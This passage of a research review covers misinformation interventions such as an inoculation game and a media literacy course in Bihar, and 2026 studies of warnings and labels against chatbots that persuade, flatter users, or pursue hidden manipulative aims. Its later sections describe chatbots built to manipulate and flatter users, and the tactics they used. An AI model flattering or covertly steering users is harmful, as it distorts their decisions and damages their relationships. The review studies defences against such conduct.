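One reason is that researchers calculate discernment differently. Lu and colleagues used the gap between ratings of true and false items, which can grow even if people only become more cautious. Suppose that before playing, people believe 90% of true headlines and 50% of false ones. If the game makes them equally more cautious about all headlines, belief might fall to 78% for true ones and 31% for false ones. The gap would widen from 40 points to 47, even though d′, the signal detection measure of how well people tell true from false, would stay the same.

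Something like this seems to have happened in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022). Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden tested Bad News with misinformation that had circulated online, and reported that players' discernment improved. They acknowledged that trust in real news sometimes fell and sometimes rose, and suspected that this depended on the headlines. According to Seabrooke and colleagues' summary, a signal detection analysis of the first experiment, with 1,216 players, shows that discernment rose by only 0.02, while responses shifted towards "false" by 0.37.

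The calculation can't explain all of Lu and colleagues' results, because they also found a rise in belief in true information, which general suspicion would not produce. But that rise was largest in studies of climate change, where an inoculation message often just states the scientific consensus. Readers may have learned that one fact without becoming better judges of anything else. Seabrooke and colleagues also point out that inoculation mostly lowered trust in real news in the studies that both Lu's team and the 2023 reanalysis covered.

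Simchon and colleagues avoided the problem with the simple gap, so something else must explain their disagreement with the critics. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford finds their analysis impressive but notes that all 33 experiments came from the extended research group that developed the interventions. If the false items in all of them were unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more experiments would not help. The experiments' shared origin is a good reason to give extra weight to outside teams such as Graham's, but it can't explain the disagreement with Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, because the five papers they reanalysed came from the same group.

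The two results on discernment may be compatible. A small true gain would fit the wide interval in the 2023 reanalysis, and an analysis of 37,025 people could detect it. Simchon and colleagues also used a hierarchical model, which estimates the effects in all the experiments together. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated a separate score for each person, and with two true headlines and three false ones, each score is based on only six comparisons.

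The two analyses do conflict over suspicion, probably in part because of the headlines used to test players. In one experiment on Bad News, players became more suspicious when they rated ambiguous headlines, but not when they rated headlines whose truth was easier to judge. An average across experiments therefore depends on how many used ambiguous headlines. If people mostly see obscure stories in their own feeds, the results for ambiguous headlines are more relevant.

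The studies also differ in whether they ask participants to identify falsehood or manipulation. Bad News teaches that polarising language is a warning sign, but Seabrooke and colleagues cite research showing that reputable newspapers' coverage of COVID-19 was highly polarised. A player who applies the lesson to a true but polarising report will distrust it, which is the wrong answer on a test of truth. The first video experiments instead counted spotting the technique as the right answer. Combining results from the two kinds of test could overstate how well inoculation protects people from false news.

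Each of the main teams has a stake in the dispute. Van der Linden, an author of the Simchon analysis, helped design both the games and the videos, and his co-author Lewandowsky worked on the first videos. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, who criticise these treatments, have developed a rival method in which people learn by sorting many true and false headlines.

An analysis by another team could help settle the dispute. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024) is a plan by Pfänder and colleagues to reanalyse individual participants' answers from studies found through a systematic literature search, so the data would come from more than one laboratory. They intend to reduce every rating to "accurate" or "not accurate" and drop answers at the midpoint of a scale, which loses information but makes the studies comparable. The plan contains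 only simulated data, so it is not yet evidence for either side.

On current evidence, Bad News probably makes many players somewhat more suspicious of all news for a while, and any gain in discernment is probably small. The suspicion may not last long. In one experiment it had disappeared nine weeks after the game, and players of Go Viral! stopped overrating how manipulative true posts were within a week. The evidence on discernment is better for the videos, because their first tests had randomised control groups and matched neutral posts, which the first large study of the game lacked.

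### What people choose to read

Ratings matter less if people never open the misleading story. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues gave about half of 3,007 Americans a text on fake experts, people who seem knowledgeable but lack expertise in the subject. It explained how the tobacco industry had used them and warned that others do the same with climate change and genetically modified food. Participants then saw four headlines on each topic and said which they would click on. The share who picked a headline with reliable experts rose from 63.6% to 73.4% on climate change, and from 57.3% to 61.3% on genetically modified food.

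Nearly all of the change came from people avoiding bad headlines. The text made them less willing to click on all four headlines with fake experts, while its effects on the four reliable ones were small and mixed. It made people somewhat less willing to click on one reliable headline, which cited 90 Nobel laureates on the safety of genetically modified food. Readers may have taken the laureates for another group with impressive titles and the wrong expertise. Overall this looks like better discernment, since blanket distrust would have made people less willing to click on all the reliable headlines. But the text had also told readers what scientists believe about both subjects, and people only reported what they would click on.

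Participants then read a misleading article on one of the two subjects. It reduced the accuracy of beliefs about climate change by 0.087 points on a four-point scale among people who had not read the inoculation text, and by 0.054 points among those who had. For modified food, the drops were 0.115 and 0.064. The drops were roughly 40% smaller after inoculation, but neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish whether the text protected people who then read the article.

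A larger experiment had less encouraging results. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues, 2023) tested six short inoculation texts on 6,816 people, who then read 20 real tweets containing climate disinformation. Without inoculation, the tweets lowered by 0.24 standard deviations the effort participants put into a task with real environmental benefits. The texts gave almost no protection against this or against the tweets' effects on beliefs. They argued for trusting climate science or acting on it and did not teach manipulation techniques, so the result counts more against brief inoculation messages than against games like Bad News. None of these studies measured how players behaved after the game.

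## Media literacy lessons in Indian classrooms

Media literacy courses teach people to judge the sources and accuracy of what they read, watch and hear. They take hours, whereas a prebunking video lasts a minute or two, and a teacher can return to the same lesson for months. Governments adopted these courses before anyone had good evidence that they worked. New Jersey requires them from kindergarten onwards, and UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, ran 26 programmes across 59 countries in 2022 and 2023. Yet most experiments on "media literacy" have tested something much shorter than a course, in one case a single tweet.

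Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Misinformation Early*, tested a full media literacy course in Bihar, India's poorest state. They recruited 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages and randomly chose about half of the villages for the Bihar Information and Media Literacy Initiative. Pupils in the other villages took four classes in conversational English. Before the random assignment, families signed up for a free government course that offered a certificate, and pupils learned the subject only at their first class. This avoided the mismatch between groups that weakened the Instagram trial.

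### What the course taught

The course had four 90-minute classes, two or three weeks apart, with homework in between.

| Class | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | What misinformation is, where it appears and what harm it does, with local examples such as doctored images on WhatsApp |
| 2 | Confirmation bias and other errors of thinking, biases in the news media, and critical thinking |
| 3 | How to judge a source, check a claim and decide whether to share it |
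| 4 | Why vaccines matter, and how to talk to relatives who spread misinformation |

Nearly all the examples were about health. Teachers told pupils to notice emotional language, not to trust a claim just because it came from someone of their own ethnic group, and to ask who was qualified to speak on the subject. The researchers did not recommend particular newspapers or channels, partly because pupils got most of their information from family and friends. In the last class, one pupil played a parent repeating a false claim at dinner and another played the child who had to respond. The average pupil attended three of the four classes.

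### Judging new claims

In the weeks after the course, interviewers asked pupils to rate four true and four false health claims, only two of which had come up in class. Pupils assigned to the course were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true claims from false ones than pupils assigned to English classes. They were also 0.21 standard deviations better at choosing what to share, and did better by the same amount at choosing which sources to trust. Their views on health changed by 0.21 standard deviations too. They saw vaccines as safer and said they would rely less on alternative medicine for serious illnesses. These figures include pupils who skipped classes, so they understate the effect on those who attended.

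About four months after the course, the researchers telephoned 2,059 of the pupils. The gain in discernment on health claims was still 0.26. It was 0.31 on political stories, although teachers had avoided politics and the stories had spread after the course ended, during the 2024 general election. This is the best evidence that pupils had learned a general skill as well as some facts about health.

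Part of the first gain could still have come from general suspicion. Pupils became slightly more sceptical of all the claims, but the true ones, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, were so familiar that nearly everyone already believed them. As with Bad News, that could widen the gap between belief in true and false claims without making pupils better at telling them apart.

The follow-up suggests that general suspicion explains little of the lasting effect. Four months after the course, belief in false health claims was 0.33 standard deviations lower than in the control group, while belief in true ones was only 0.06 lower, which was not statistically significant. For political stories, the figures were 0.31 and 0.01. If pupils had become equally more cautious about everything, belief might have fallen from 95% to 91% for true claims and from 55% to 43% for false ones. Those falls are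 similar in standard deviations, at 0.18 and 0.24, because people vary so little on beliefs that nearly everyone holds.

The course had less effect on behaviour. Interviewers offered pupils a lottery for a subscription to either a newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and invited them to become "truth ambassadors" to help counter false rumours in a crisis. Overall, the course made no significant difference to these choices. Amar and colleagues report a rise only among boys and suggest that social norms keep girls out of public roles, but the difference between boys and girls on these two choices was not significant (p = 0.15).

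Pupils who took the course also did no better than the control group on questions about biases in the media and in their own thinking, which the second class had covered. This is almost the reverse of the result for prebunking videos, whose viewers could name a technique when asked but mostly did not use that knowledge in a feed. It seems people can become better judges of claims without being able to explain how others mislead them. However, an interviewer asked the pupils to judge each claim, and nobody has tested whether they do so unprompted.

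The researchers also telephoned a parent or guardian of each pupil in the follow-up. Those whose children had taken the course were 0.27 standard deviations better at judging health claims than the others, a gain about as large as the pupils'. They had attended no classes, but the pupils had brought home summary sheets, and some homework involved family discussions. The researchers found no robust change in the parents' other answers, so the parents may have learned facts about particular remedies rather than a habit of checking claims.

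Better teachers may account for some of these results. The researchers' partner chose 50 people from 400 applicants, including journalists and fact-checkers, to teach the media literacy classes. A different consultant recruited the English teachers, so the trial does not separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the teachers.

### Shorter lessons

Badrinathan had already tried a much shorter lesson in Bihar during the 2019 general election (*Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, 2021). Instructors gave some of the 1,224 participants an hour of in-person training at home. They discussed inoculation and corrections of false stories, and explained why people should verify what they receive. On average, the training did not significantly improve people's ability to identify misinformation, but supporters of the ruling party, the BJP, became worse at judging stories that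 suited their own side.

In 2017, Facebook put an even shorter lesson, "Tips to Spot False News", at the top of users' news feeds in 14 countries. One tip was to be sceptical of shocking headlines. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) showed ten of the tips to Americans and six adapted ones to Indians, then asked them to rate published headlines. They ran an online survey in each country and a face-to-face survey in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh, which borders Bihar.

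| Lesson | Time | Effect on discernment | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| School course, Bihar | 6 hours | Rose by 0.32 standard deviations | 0.26 after four months |
| Home lesson, Bihar | 1 hour | No significant gain | Not reported |
| Tips, United States | A few minutes | Gap between mainstream and false news grew by 26.5% | About a third of the gain left after three weeks |
| Tips, India, online | A few minutes | Gap grew by 17.5% | No detectable effect a few weeks later |
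| Tips, Uttar Pradesh, face to face | A few minutes | No detectable gain | No detectable effect a few weeks later |

The American participants became better at telling false headlines from mainstream ones. The share of false headlines they rated as accurate fell from 32% to 24%, while the share for mainstream headlines fell only from 57% to 55%. In the online Indian sample, the shares fell from 49% to 44% and from 63% to 60%. Converting these rounded percentages into d′ gives a gain of about 0.19 in the United States but only 0.05 in India, so the Indian participants mostly became more suspicious of headlines in general. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* reports that tips had this side effect among American adults too.

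Among the American participants who let researchers track their browsing, the tips also had no measurable effect on later visits to false news sites. So neither the tips nor the school course has been shown to change what people do outside a survey.

### Why the course did better

The Bihar course differed from the shorter lessons in many ways, so it is hard to say which differences mattered. Length is the obvious candidate, because Amar and colleagues found no effects among pupils who had attended fewer than two classes, and most outcomes improved only after three. But pupils chose how many classes to attend, and the keener ones may have learned more for other reasons.

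Trials in East Africa offer better support for long courses. Semakula, Rose and colleagues (2025) tested ten lessons on judging health claims in 80 Kenyan schools. A year later, 53.2% of pupils in schools that gave the lessons passed a test of critical thinking, against 32.2% in the other schools. The difference is roughly half a standard deviation, although the test covered the skills taught in the lessons. A team that included Sewankambo, Rosenbaum and Oxman (2025) ran a similar trial in Rwanda with ten 40-minute lessons, slightly more than the six hours in Bihar. In *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues describe an earlier trial with Ugandan children aged 10 to 12, which also had a one-year follow-up. Amar and colleagues believed theirs was the first rigorous test of a sustained classroom course against misinformation. That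 is true only if misinformation excludes unreliable claims about medical treatments, and it would be odd to exclude them when the course was about health.

Published research may overstate the benefits of school lessons. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, describes a review in which lessons on evaluating health claims generally had short-term benefits, but warns that researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished.

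Long courses also allow repetition, and each class in Bihar began with a review of the earlier ones. Repetition is probably part of why the gains lasted, since the effect of a prebunking video can disappear within two weeks without a reminder. But nobody has compared six hours of teaching in one day with the same six hours spread over several months.

Jeevika, a state agency that many families already trusted, also backed the course. Over 95% of parents said they would enrol their children in such a programme again, and more than a quarter of those mentioned their trust in Jeevika. The agency backed the English classes too, so its support cannot by itself explain the difference between the groups. Its support may have brought pupils back for the later classes, and may have made the advice on misinformation more convincing.

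Age is a weaker explanation. The Social Science Research Council's *Equipping Teens to Give Health Misinformation a Miss in Bihar, India* (2024) reports that the researchers chose teenagers because their attitudes are probably easier to change. But older and younger pupils in the trial benefited about equally, and the parents' gains show that adults can learn too. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience to fake news* also reports success with people well past school age.

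Political identity could explain why the 2019 lesson failed. It took place during an election and people judged political stories, whereas the school course dealt with health. Amar and colleagues found no sign that party loyalty changed the course's effect, but they had to estimate each household's loyalty from what local leaders said about how different castes voted, and they made the comparison in the first survey, which had no political stories. Guess and colleagues asked people directly about their politics and found no consistent evidence that the tips worked better on headlines that went against a reader's party. The 2019 setback among BJP supporters may therefore be a chance result in a subgroup of a small sample.

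*Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* reports on a Hungarian experiment in which people were better at judging pro-government news four weeks after the intervention, but not significantly better at judging pro-opposition news.

The pupils in Bihar may also have had more to learn than most people in misinformation studies. In the control group, 55% believed that exorcism can cure snake bites. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which pooled results from 40 countries, found that when asked, people rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. Six hours of instruction might achieve less where people already have the skill but don't bother to use it.

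Badrinathan's next study may help distinguish between these explanations. It will compare two ways of teaching media literacy in Brazilian public schools, according to Schoenberger, a journalist who wrote about the Bihar trial.

### Cost and reach

Amar and colleagues estimate that the course costs $4.84 per pupil, or less than a dollar if public school teachers give the classes and development costs are excluded. The cheaper version is less certain to work. The researchers hired outside teachers because those in Bihar's public schools were overburdened and often absent.

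The YouTube campaign spent about a dollar for each extra person who could name a technique, so $4.84 would help about five people answer one question correctly within a day. The same amount spent on the course would move one typical pupil from the middle of the class to the 61st percentile. Most of that gain would remain after four months, and a parent would also benefit somewhat. The course looks like better value if the aim is lasting judgement, although the comparison mixes American advertising prices with Indian teaching costs.

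The advert is much easier to expand than the course. About 6,800 pupils were assigned to the course, while nearly a million people watched at least 30 seconds of the YouTube videos. An advertiser can reach another million by paying for more views, but a school system needs more teachers and timetable space to expand a course. It also needs a willing government, and Schoenberger reports the concern that politicians who benefit from misinformation may not want schools to teach children to spot it. Adults are even harder to reach with a course.

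### What the lessons give away

A manipulator who sat through all four classes would learn very little. The second class covers slanted news and the scapegoating of minorities, but only in general terms, with examples. Most of the remaining material is about checking claims, such as by looking for an earlier copy of a photograph or consulting a fact-checking website. The course offers no tested messages and no advice on which falsehoods work best on whom. Nobody measured attacker uplift in any of these trials, but it is probably close to zero. Even a small uplift would matter, because under the break-even rule, a course that reached a tenth of the population and cut the effect of manipulation on them by a fifth would have no net benefit once attackers became about 2% more effective.

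Attackers are most likely to gain by learning which checks to evade. Pupils learned to look for WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" tag, so a propagandist could avoid the tag by pasting a rumour into a new message. A search for earlier copies of a picture will find nothing if an AI system has just generated it, and anyone who reads Facebook's tips can write a calmer headline. Experienced propagandists hardly need a school course to discover these easy tricks, but the tricks show that checks on a message's appearance can go out of date.

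Checking a claim with someone who knows the subject is harder to evade, because the manipulator would have to mislead that person too. The pupils learned, for example, to take health questions to government health workers. The same habit could help someone whose chatbot has praised her plan to open an umbrella shop in the desert. She could ask a local shopkeeper how often it rains, even if she has never been taught how language models work.

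## Warnings to people talking with chatbots

A warning on a chatbot can appear while the user is typing, whereas a school course has to prepare pupils for misleading claims they may meet months later. Showing the warning to everyone also costs almost nothing. But someone can decide that a chatbot is biased and still take its advice. Several experiments published in 2026 measured both people's trust in a chatbot and its influence on them, and the two did not always change together.

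### A warning before a political argument

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning of fewer than 60 words. The warning explains that language models make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

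In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had told to use either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against the participant's starting view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. Some participants saw the warning before the conversation and others saw no warning. In the second experiment, a third group saw the warning plus a sentence revealing which side the researchers had told the chatbot to take.

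Participants gave their views before and after a conversation of at least three exchanges. In the housing experiment, those who had read the warning moved 1.81 points less towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.74 to 2.89). In the second experiment, the general warning reduced movement by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance, and the version that revealed the chatbot's side reduced it by 3.50. Revealing the side therefore had no detectable added benefit, but the experiment had only about 400 people in each group and could have missed a benefit of two or three points. Perhaps people didn't need to be told, since a chatbot that argues against them reveals its side within a message or two.

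Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut attitude change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). The effect did not vary significantly between topics or between factual and emotional appeals. This is encouraging because a warning about one-sidedness also applies to calm, factual arguments, which the prebunking videos barely covered.

Trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points more on a 100-point scale among people who saw a warning than among those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people against political persuasion without making them distrust AI in general. But a person can trust AI in general and still dismiss everything a particular chatbot says. Every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the results cannot show whether warned people would distrust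 only the chatbots that do so. Testing that would require another group to read the same warning and then talk to a chatbot giving balanced, accurate information.

### The baseline behind the 48%

The 48% is a share of how much people's answers changed between the first survey and the second, and persuasion did not cause all of that change. The chatbot pushed people with low scores up and people with high scores down, but some of them had given an unusually extreme answer the first time, by chance or carelessness, and would have given a more moderate one the second time without any conversation. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that the change is not a clean measure of persuasion. They had no group that skipped the conversation, so they could not measure how much answers change without one.

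Comparing people who saw the warning with people who did not is still sound, because the drift should be the same in both groups. If anything, drift would make the warning's percentage effect look too small. For example, if drift accounts for 3 points of an 8-point change and the warning removes 2 points, the warning has removed 40% of the real persuasion (2 of 5 points), but the calculation would give 25% (2 of 8).

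The pooled results look smaller in points than in percentages. People who saw no warning moved by 8.42 points on average, and the warning reduced this by 2.06 points (95% interval 0.73 to 3.40), or 24%, about half of the headline figure. The two figures differ because Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each of 32 comparisons and then averaged the percentages, which weights the comparisons differently from averaging the points.

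For example, suppose a chatbot moves people by 4 points on housing and 12 points on other topics, and the warning halves both. If the two experiments count equally, the average movement is 8 points. But the housing experiment was larger and more precise, so an average of the reductions that gives it more weight could be close to 2 points, the housing figure. The pooled reduction would then be only about a quarter of the average movement, even though the warning halved persuasion in both experiments.

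The real results are less tidy than this. A reduction of 3.2 to 3.5 points in the second experiment would be half of the movement only if people without a warning had moved about 7 points. Averaging percentages can also exaggerate the effect. Where people without a warning happened to move a lot, the warning looks more effective and the percentage looks more precise, so that comparison gets more weight in the average. The warning seems to have removed between a quarter and a half of the movement, but the figure of two points in a hundred is more dependable.

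Participants who had just read that chatbots can manipulate them may also have been reluctant to report that one had, which could account for some of those two points.

Attackers learn nothing new from the warning. The harder problem is getting people to see it, because the operator of a manipulative chatbot has no reason to display it. People would have to see it somewhere else, but the experiments tested it only immediately before the conversation.

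### Playing the part of a model in training

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried a longer lesson called LLMimic. Players act as a language model in training, rather than as a manipulator as in Bad News. The lesson has three stages and takes about 15 minutes. Players first predict the next word in a text, as a model does when it learns from large amounts of writing. They then answer questions by imitating sample answers. Finally, they choose between two acceptable answers, earning a reward for picking the one that a scoring system rates higher and seeing a score get worse when they choose badly.

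The lesson includes some material on persuasion. Players produce messages about losing weight that appeal to authority or logic, and they see how a model can use emotion and personal details. These examples show in general terms what makes chatbots persuasive, but they would not help anyone build a more persuasive one.

The researchers assigned 274 Americans to LLMimic or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then met one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause, like a fraudster. The third helped people book a hotel in New York and promoted certain hotels as "featured". Participants knew the payments were imaginary.

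People who had played LLMimic had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted than people who had watched the history video. If half of the video group did what the chatbot wanted, about 37% of the LLMimic group would have done so, which is a drop of about a quarter rather than 42%. The evidence is weak, since the 95% interval for the 37% figure would run from 26% to 49%.

Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, so the lesson made people resist a children's charity as well as a fraudster. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation but also see signs of discernment. Among participants who agreed to pay, those who had played LLMimic gave more to the charity ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the fraudster ($43.18 against $60.82). This evidence is thin, because roughly 14 people (about a third of those who met the fraudster after the history video) agreed to pay, and none of them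 was spending real money.

It is also unclear why the lesson worked. Players rated their knowledge of AI more highly afterwards, but those with higher ratings were no better at resisting the chatbots. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the lesson and after the video, so lower trust does not explain the difference between them either. The examples of persuasion may have made people more wary, and the rest of the lesson may have added little. In that case, Orchinik and Rand's short warning might work as well and take only a few seconds. A trial that gave some people LLMimic and others the short warning could test this.

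### Labels on a flattering chatbot

Someone who asks a chatbot about her plan for an umbrella shop in the desert faces a different risk from someone arguing with one about housing, because the chatbot takes her side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with people seeking advice about conflicts in their own lives. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. According to the 2025 preprint, participants described sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as objective or fair about equally often. In the preprint, the researchers suggested testing disclaimers and inoculation as remedies.

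Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, ran such a test with 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real dispute, such as one about excluding someone, over eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. A quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout:

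- a statement that the chatbot was AI and not human
- a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, with a statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being

The first banner, a simple AI disclosure, changed nothing that the researchers measured. Lawmakers have taken an interest in such labels, and Ibrahim and colleagues describe them as the focus of recent proposals. The two warnings about sycophancy lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and both lowered its perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations. They also made people less inclined to use the chatbot again. The effects were small but statistically significant.

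The table shows whether the labels also reduced the chatbot's influence. Figures are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets, and positive numbers mean the label helped.

| Label | Less convinced of being right | More willing to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| AI, not human | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy warning | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
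| Sycophancy warning with harms | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

None of these effects is statistically significant, but Ibrahim and colleagues had set a stricter test for calling a label ineffective. They chose 0.15 as the smallest benefit worth having, and counted a result as support for "no meaningful effect" only if its whole interval lay below that. Two of the six results clearly meet this test, both for willingness to repair. Three fail it, and the upper end of the remaining interval rounds to 0.15. For the two sycophancy warnings, the study rules out a worthwhile benefit in only one of four results.

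The paper's title is too strong. The longest warning reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the two are too close to show that the warning changed one and not the other. There is better evidence that the warning affected perceived objectivity more than willingness to repair, on which its estimated effect was almost exactly zero.

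Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment does not show how much the sycophancy influenced them. A reduction of 0.09 would be disappointing if sycophancy had raised people's belief in their own rightness by a whole standard deviation, but quite good if it had raised it by only 0.2. A comparison group with an ordinary chatbot would have made the labels' effects much easier to judge.

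### Arguing against users and taking their side

The political warning seems to have worked and the sycophancy labels seem to have failed, but this difference may partly reflect how precisely the studies measured the effects. Orchinik and Rand's test statistics imply an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations for housing, and 0.14 for the general warning in their other experiment, relative to the variation left after accounting for people's first answers. Both figures lie inside the intervals for how far the sycophancy warnings reduced people's belief that they were right. Orchinik and Rand also had a better chance of detecting a small effect, because they asked the same questions before and after the conversation, which removes much of the noise.

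There are still good reasons to expect flattery to be harder to resist. Someone warned that a chatbot may be trying to change her mind can resist by keeping her opinion, whereas resisting flattery means giving up an opinion she likes. The political warning also includes a motive, the kind of information the persuasion knowledge model deals with. Nobody is usually using a sycophantic chatbot to persuade the user, so she has nobody's motives to suspect.

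Another explanation, from Ibrahim and colleagues, is that misinformation is about the outside world while sycophancy affects how users see themselves, and people may find flattering claims about themselves harder to discount. However, they also cite work by Marvel and Ju (2026) in which warning labels did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions. If flattery is no easier to resist when the subject is politics, the subject may matter less than whether the chatbot takes the user's side.

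A third possibility is that people don't notice flattery aimed at them. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and colleagues showing that users are unlikely to notice it as it happens. A general label might not help, since people accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. The owner of the umbrella shop could read the banner, agree that chatbots flatter people with bad ideas, and still assume that her own idea is good.

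Failure to notice is probably only part of the explanation, though. A researcher quoted in United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* believes that users already know chatbots flatter them, but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred. The longest label in the experiment told people about harm to their relationships, but they became no more willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues also point to older research in which flattery still influenced people who had recognised it as insincere.

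Flattery may work through feelings that a factual warning does not change. The labels may have changed what people thought of the chatbot, but none made them feel less understood, validated or cared for. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that people's dealings with other humans suffered over time, perhaps because users had got used to always feeling understood.

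Warnings might not fully protect even a perfectly rational user. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and found that a sycophantic chatbot could still lead them into confident false beliefs. Warning the simulated users did not solve the problem, according to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*.

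A simpler calculation, separate from that model, shows how this can happen. Suppose the shop owner thinks her plan is as likely to be good as bad, and that an honest chatbot would praise 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. The table shows how confident she should become if she treats each piece of praise as independent evidence.

| What she believes about the chatbot | After one piece of praise | After five |
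|---|---|---|
| Every reply is honest | 80% | 99.9% |
| Half of its replies praise any plan | 60% | 88% |
| It praises every plan | 50% | 50% |

If the chatbot in fact praises everything, she should stay at 50% after hearing its praise. A label saying that it "may" agree with her when she is wrong could put her in the middle row, where she discounts the praise sensibly but still ends up 88% sure that a bad plan is good. To protect herself, she would need a figure for how often the chatbot flatters people, and none of the labels included one.

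Sycophancy may also influence people less on some subjects than on others, which would leave less influence for a label to remove. In Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The most sycophantic version agreed with users' stated views 89.5% of the time on a standard test, while one told to put accuracy first agreed 54.8% of the time. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions, although with about 50 people per version the study could have missed a moderate effect. People did find the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

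The version with no special instructions agreed with users 71.7% of the time and was as popular as the two sycophantic ones. A label warning only about unusually sycophantic chatbots would therefore miss much of the problem.

A warning could even do harm if it led people to ignore useful advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that an ordinary chatbot, although measurably sycophantic, made people's choices more alike on average and more accurate where there was a right answer. Choices converged less when the chatbot was made more sycophantic, so flattery did have some effect. But people who dismissed the ordinary chatbot's advice as flattery would have lost some accuracy.

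### Naming tactics during the conversation

General warnings leave users to work out which replies to distrust. Two research teams have built interfaces that point out particular tactics as the chatbot uses them. Both teams measured the chatbot's influence on users as well as users' trust in it.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For example, someone who asked about managing money might get a chatbot that tried to steer them towards high-risk decisions. About half used an interface called DISARM. After the third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative, and tags then marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, its possible effect on them and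 the hidden aim it may have served.

Without DISARM, people moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The difference is half a standard deviation, about three times the effect of the political warning. Some movement would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers offered people topics on which they had given low ratings, but this applied to both groups.

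Trust in the chatbot's good intentions was also much lower among DISARM users, by 0.84 standard deviations, while their intention to act on its advice was only 0.52 lower. The effect on distrust was again larger than the effect on resistance, but here people resisted too. They did not push back at all in 40% of their messages, and they challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. They more often argued with what it had told them, for example by explaining why the advice did not fit their circumstances.

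The result is probably the best that such labels can achieve. The interface made it nearly obvious which belief the chatbot was promoting, and some people may have adjusted their final answers accordingly. Smith and colleagues did not test the labels on a harmless chatbot, so the study cannot show whether users would also have rejected good advice that carried a warning. By the end of the study, after the researchers had explained the deception, general trust in AI had fallen in both groups. The belief that AI assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among people who had used DISARM.

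The labels were also unrealistically accurate. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan stating which tactic it would use, and DISARM took its labels from that plan, which a real manipulator would not supply. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the conversation alone, they agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.35 and 0.49 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). An AI classifier scored at most 0.11 against their judgements.

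*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier that had to detect manipulation from the text. In the study, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used ten manipulative moves at set points. In one, the chatbot described a hotel warmly and gave one plain sentence to another that was cheaper and had better ratings. When the classifier detected a possible tactic, a cartoon dog barked and named it.

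| Version | How often people followed the manipulative suggestions |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.7% |
| Alert that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
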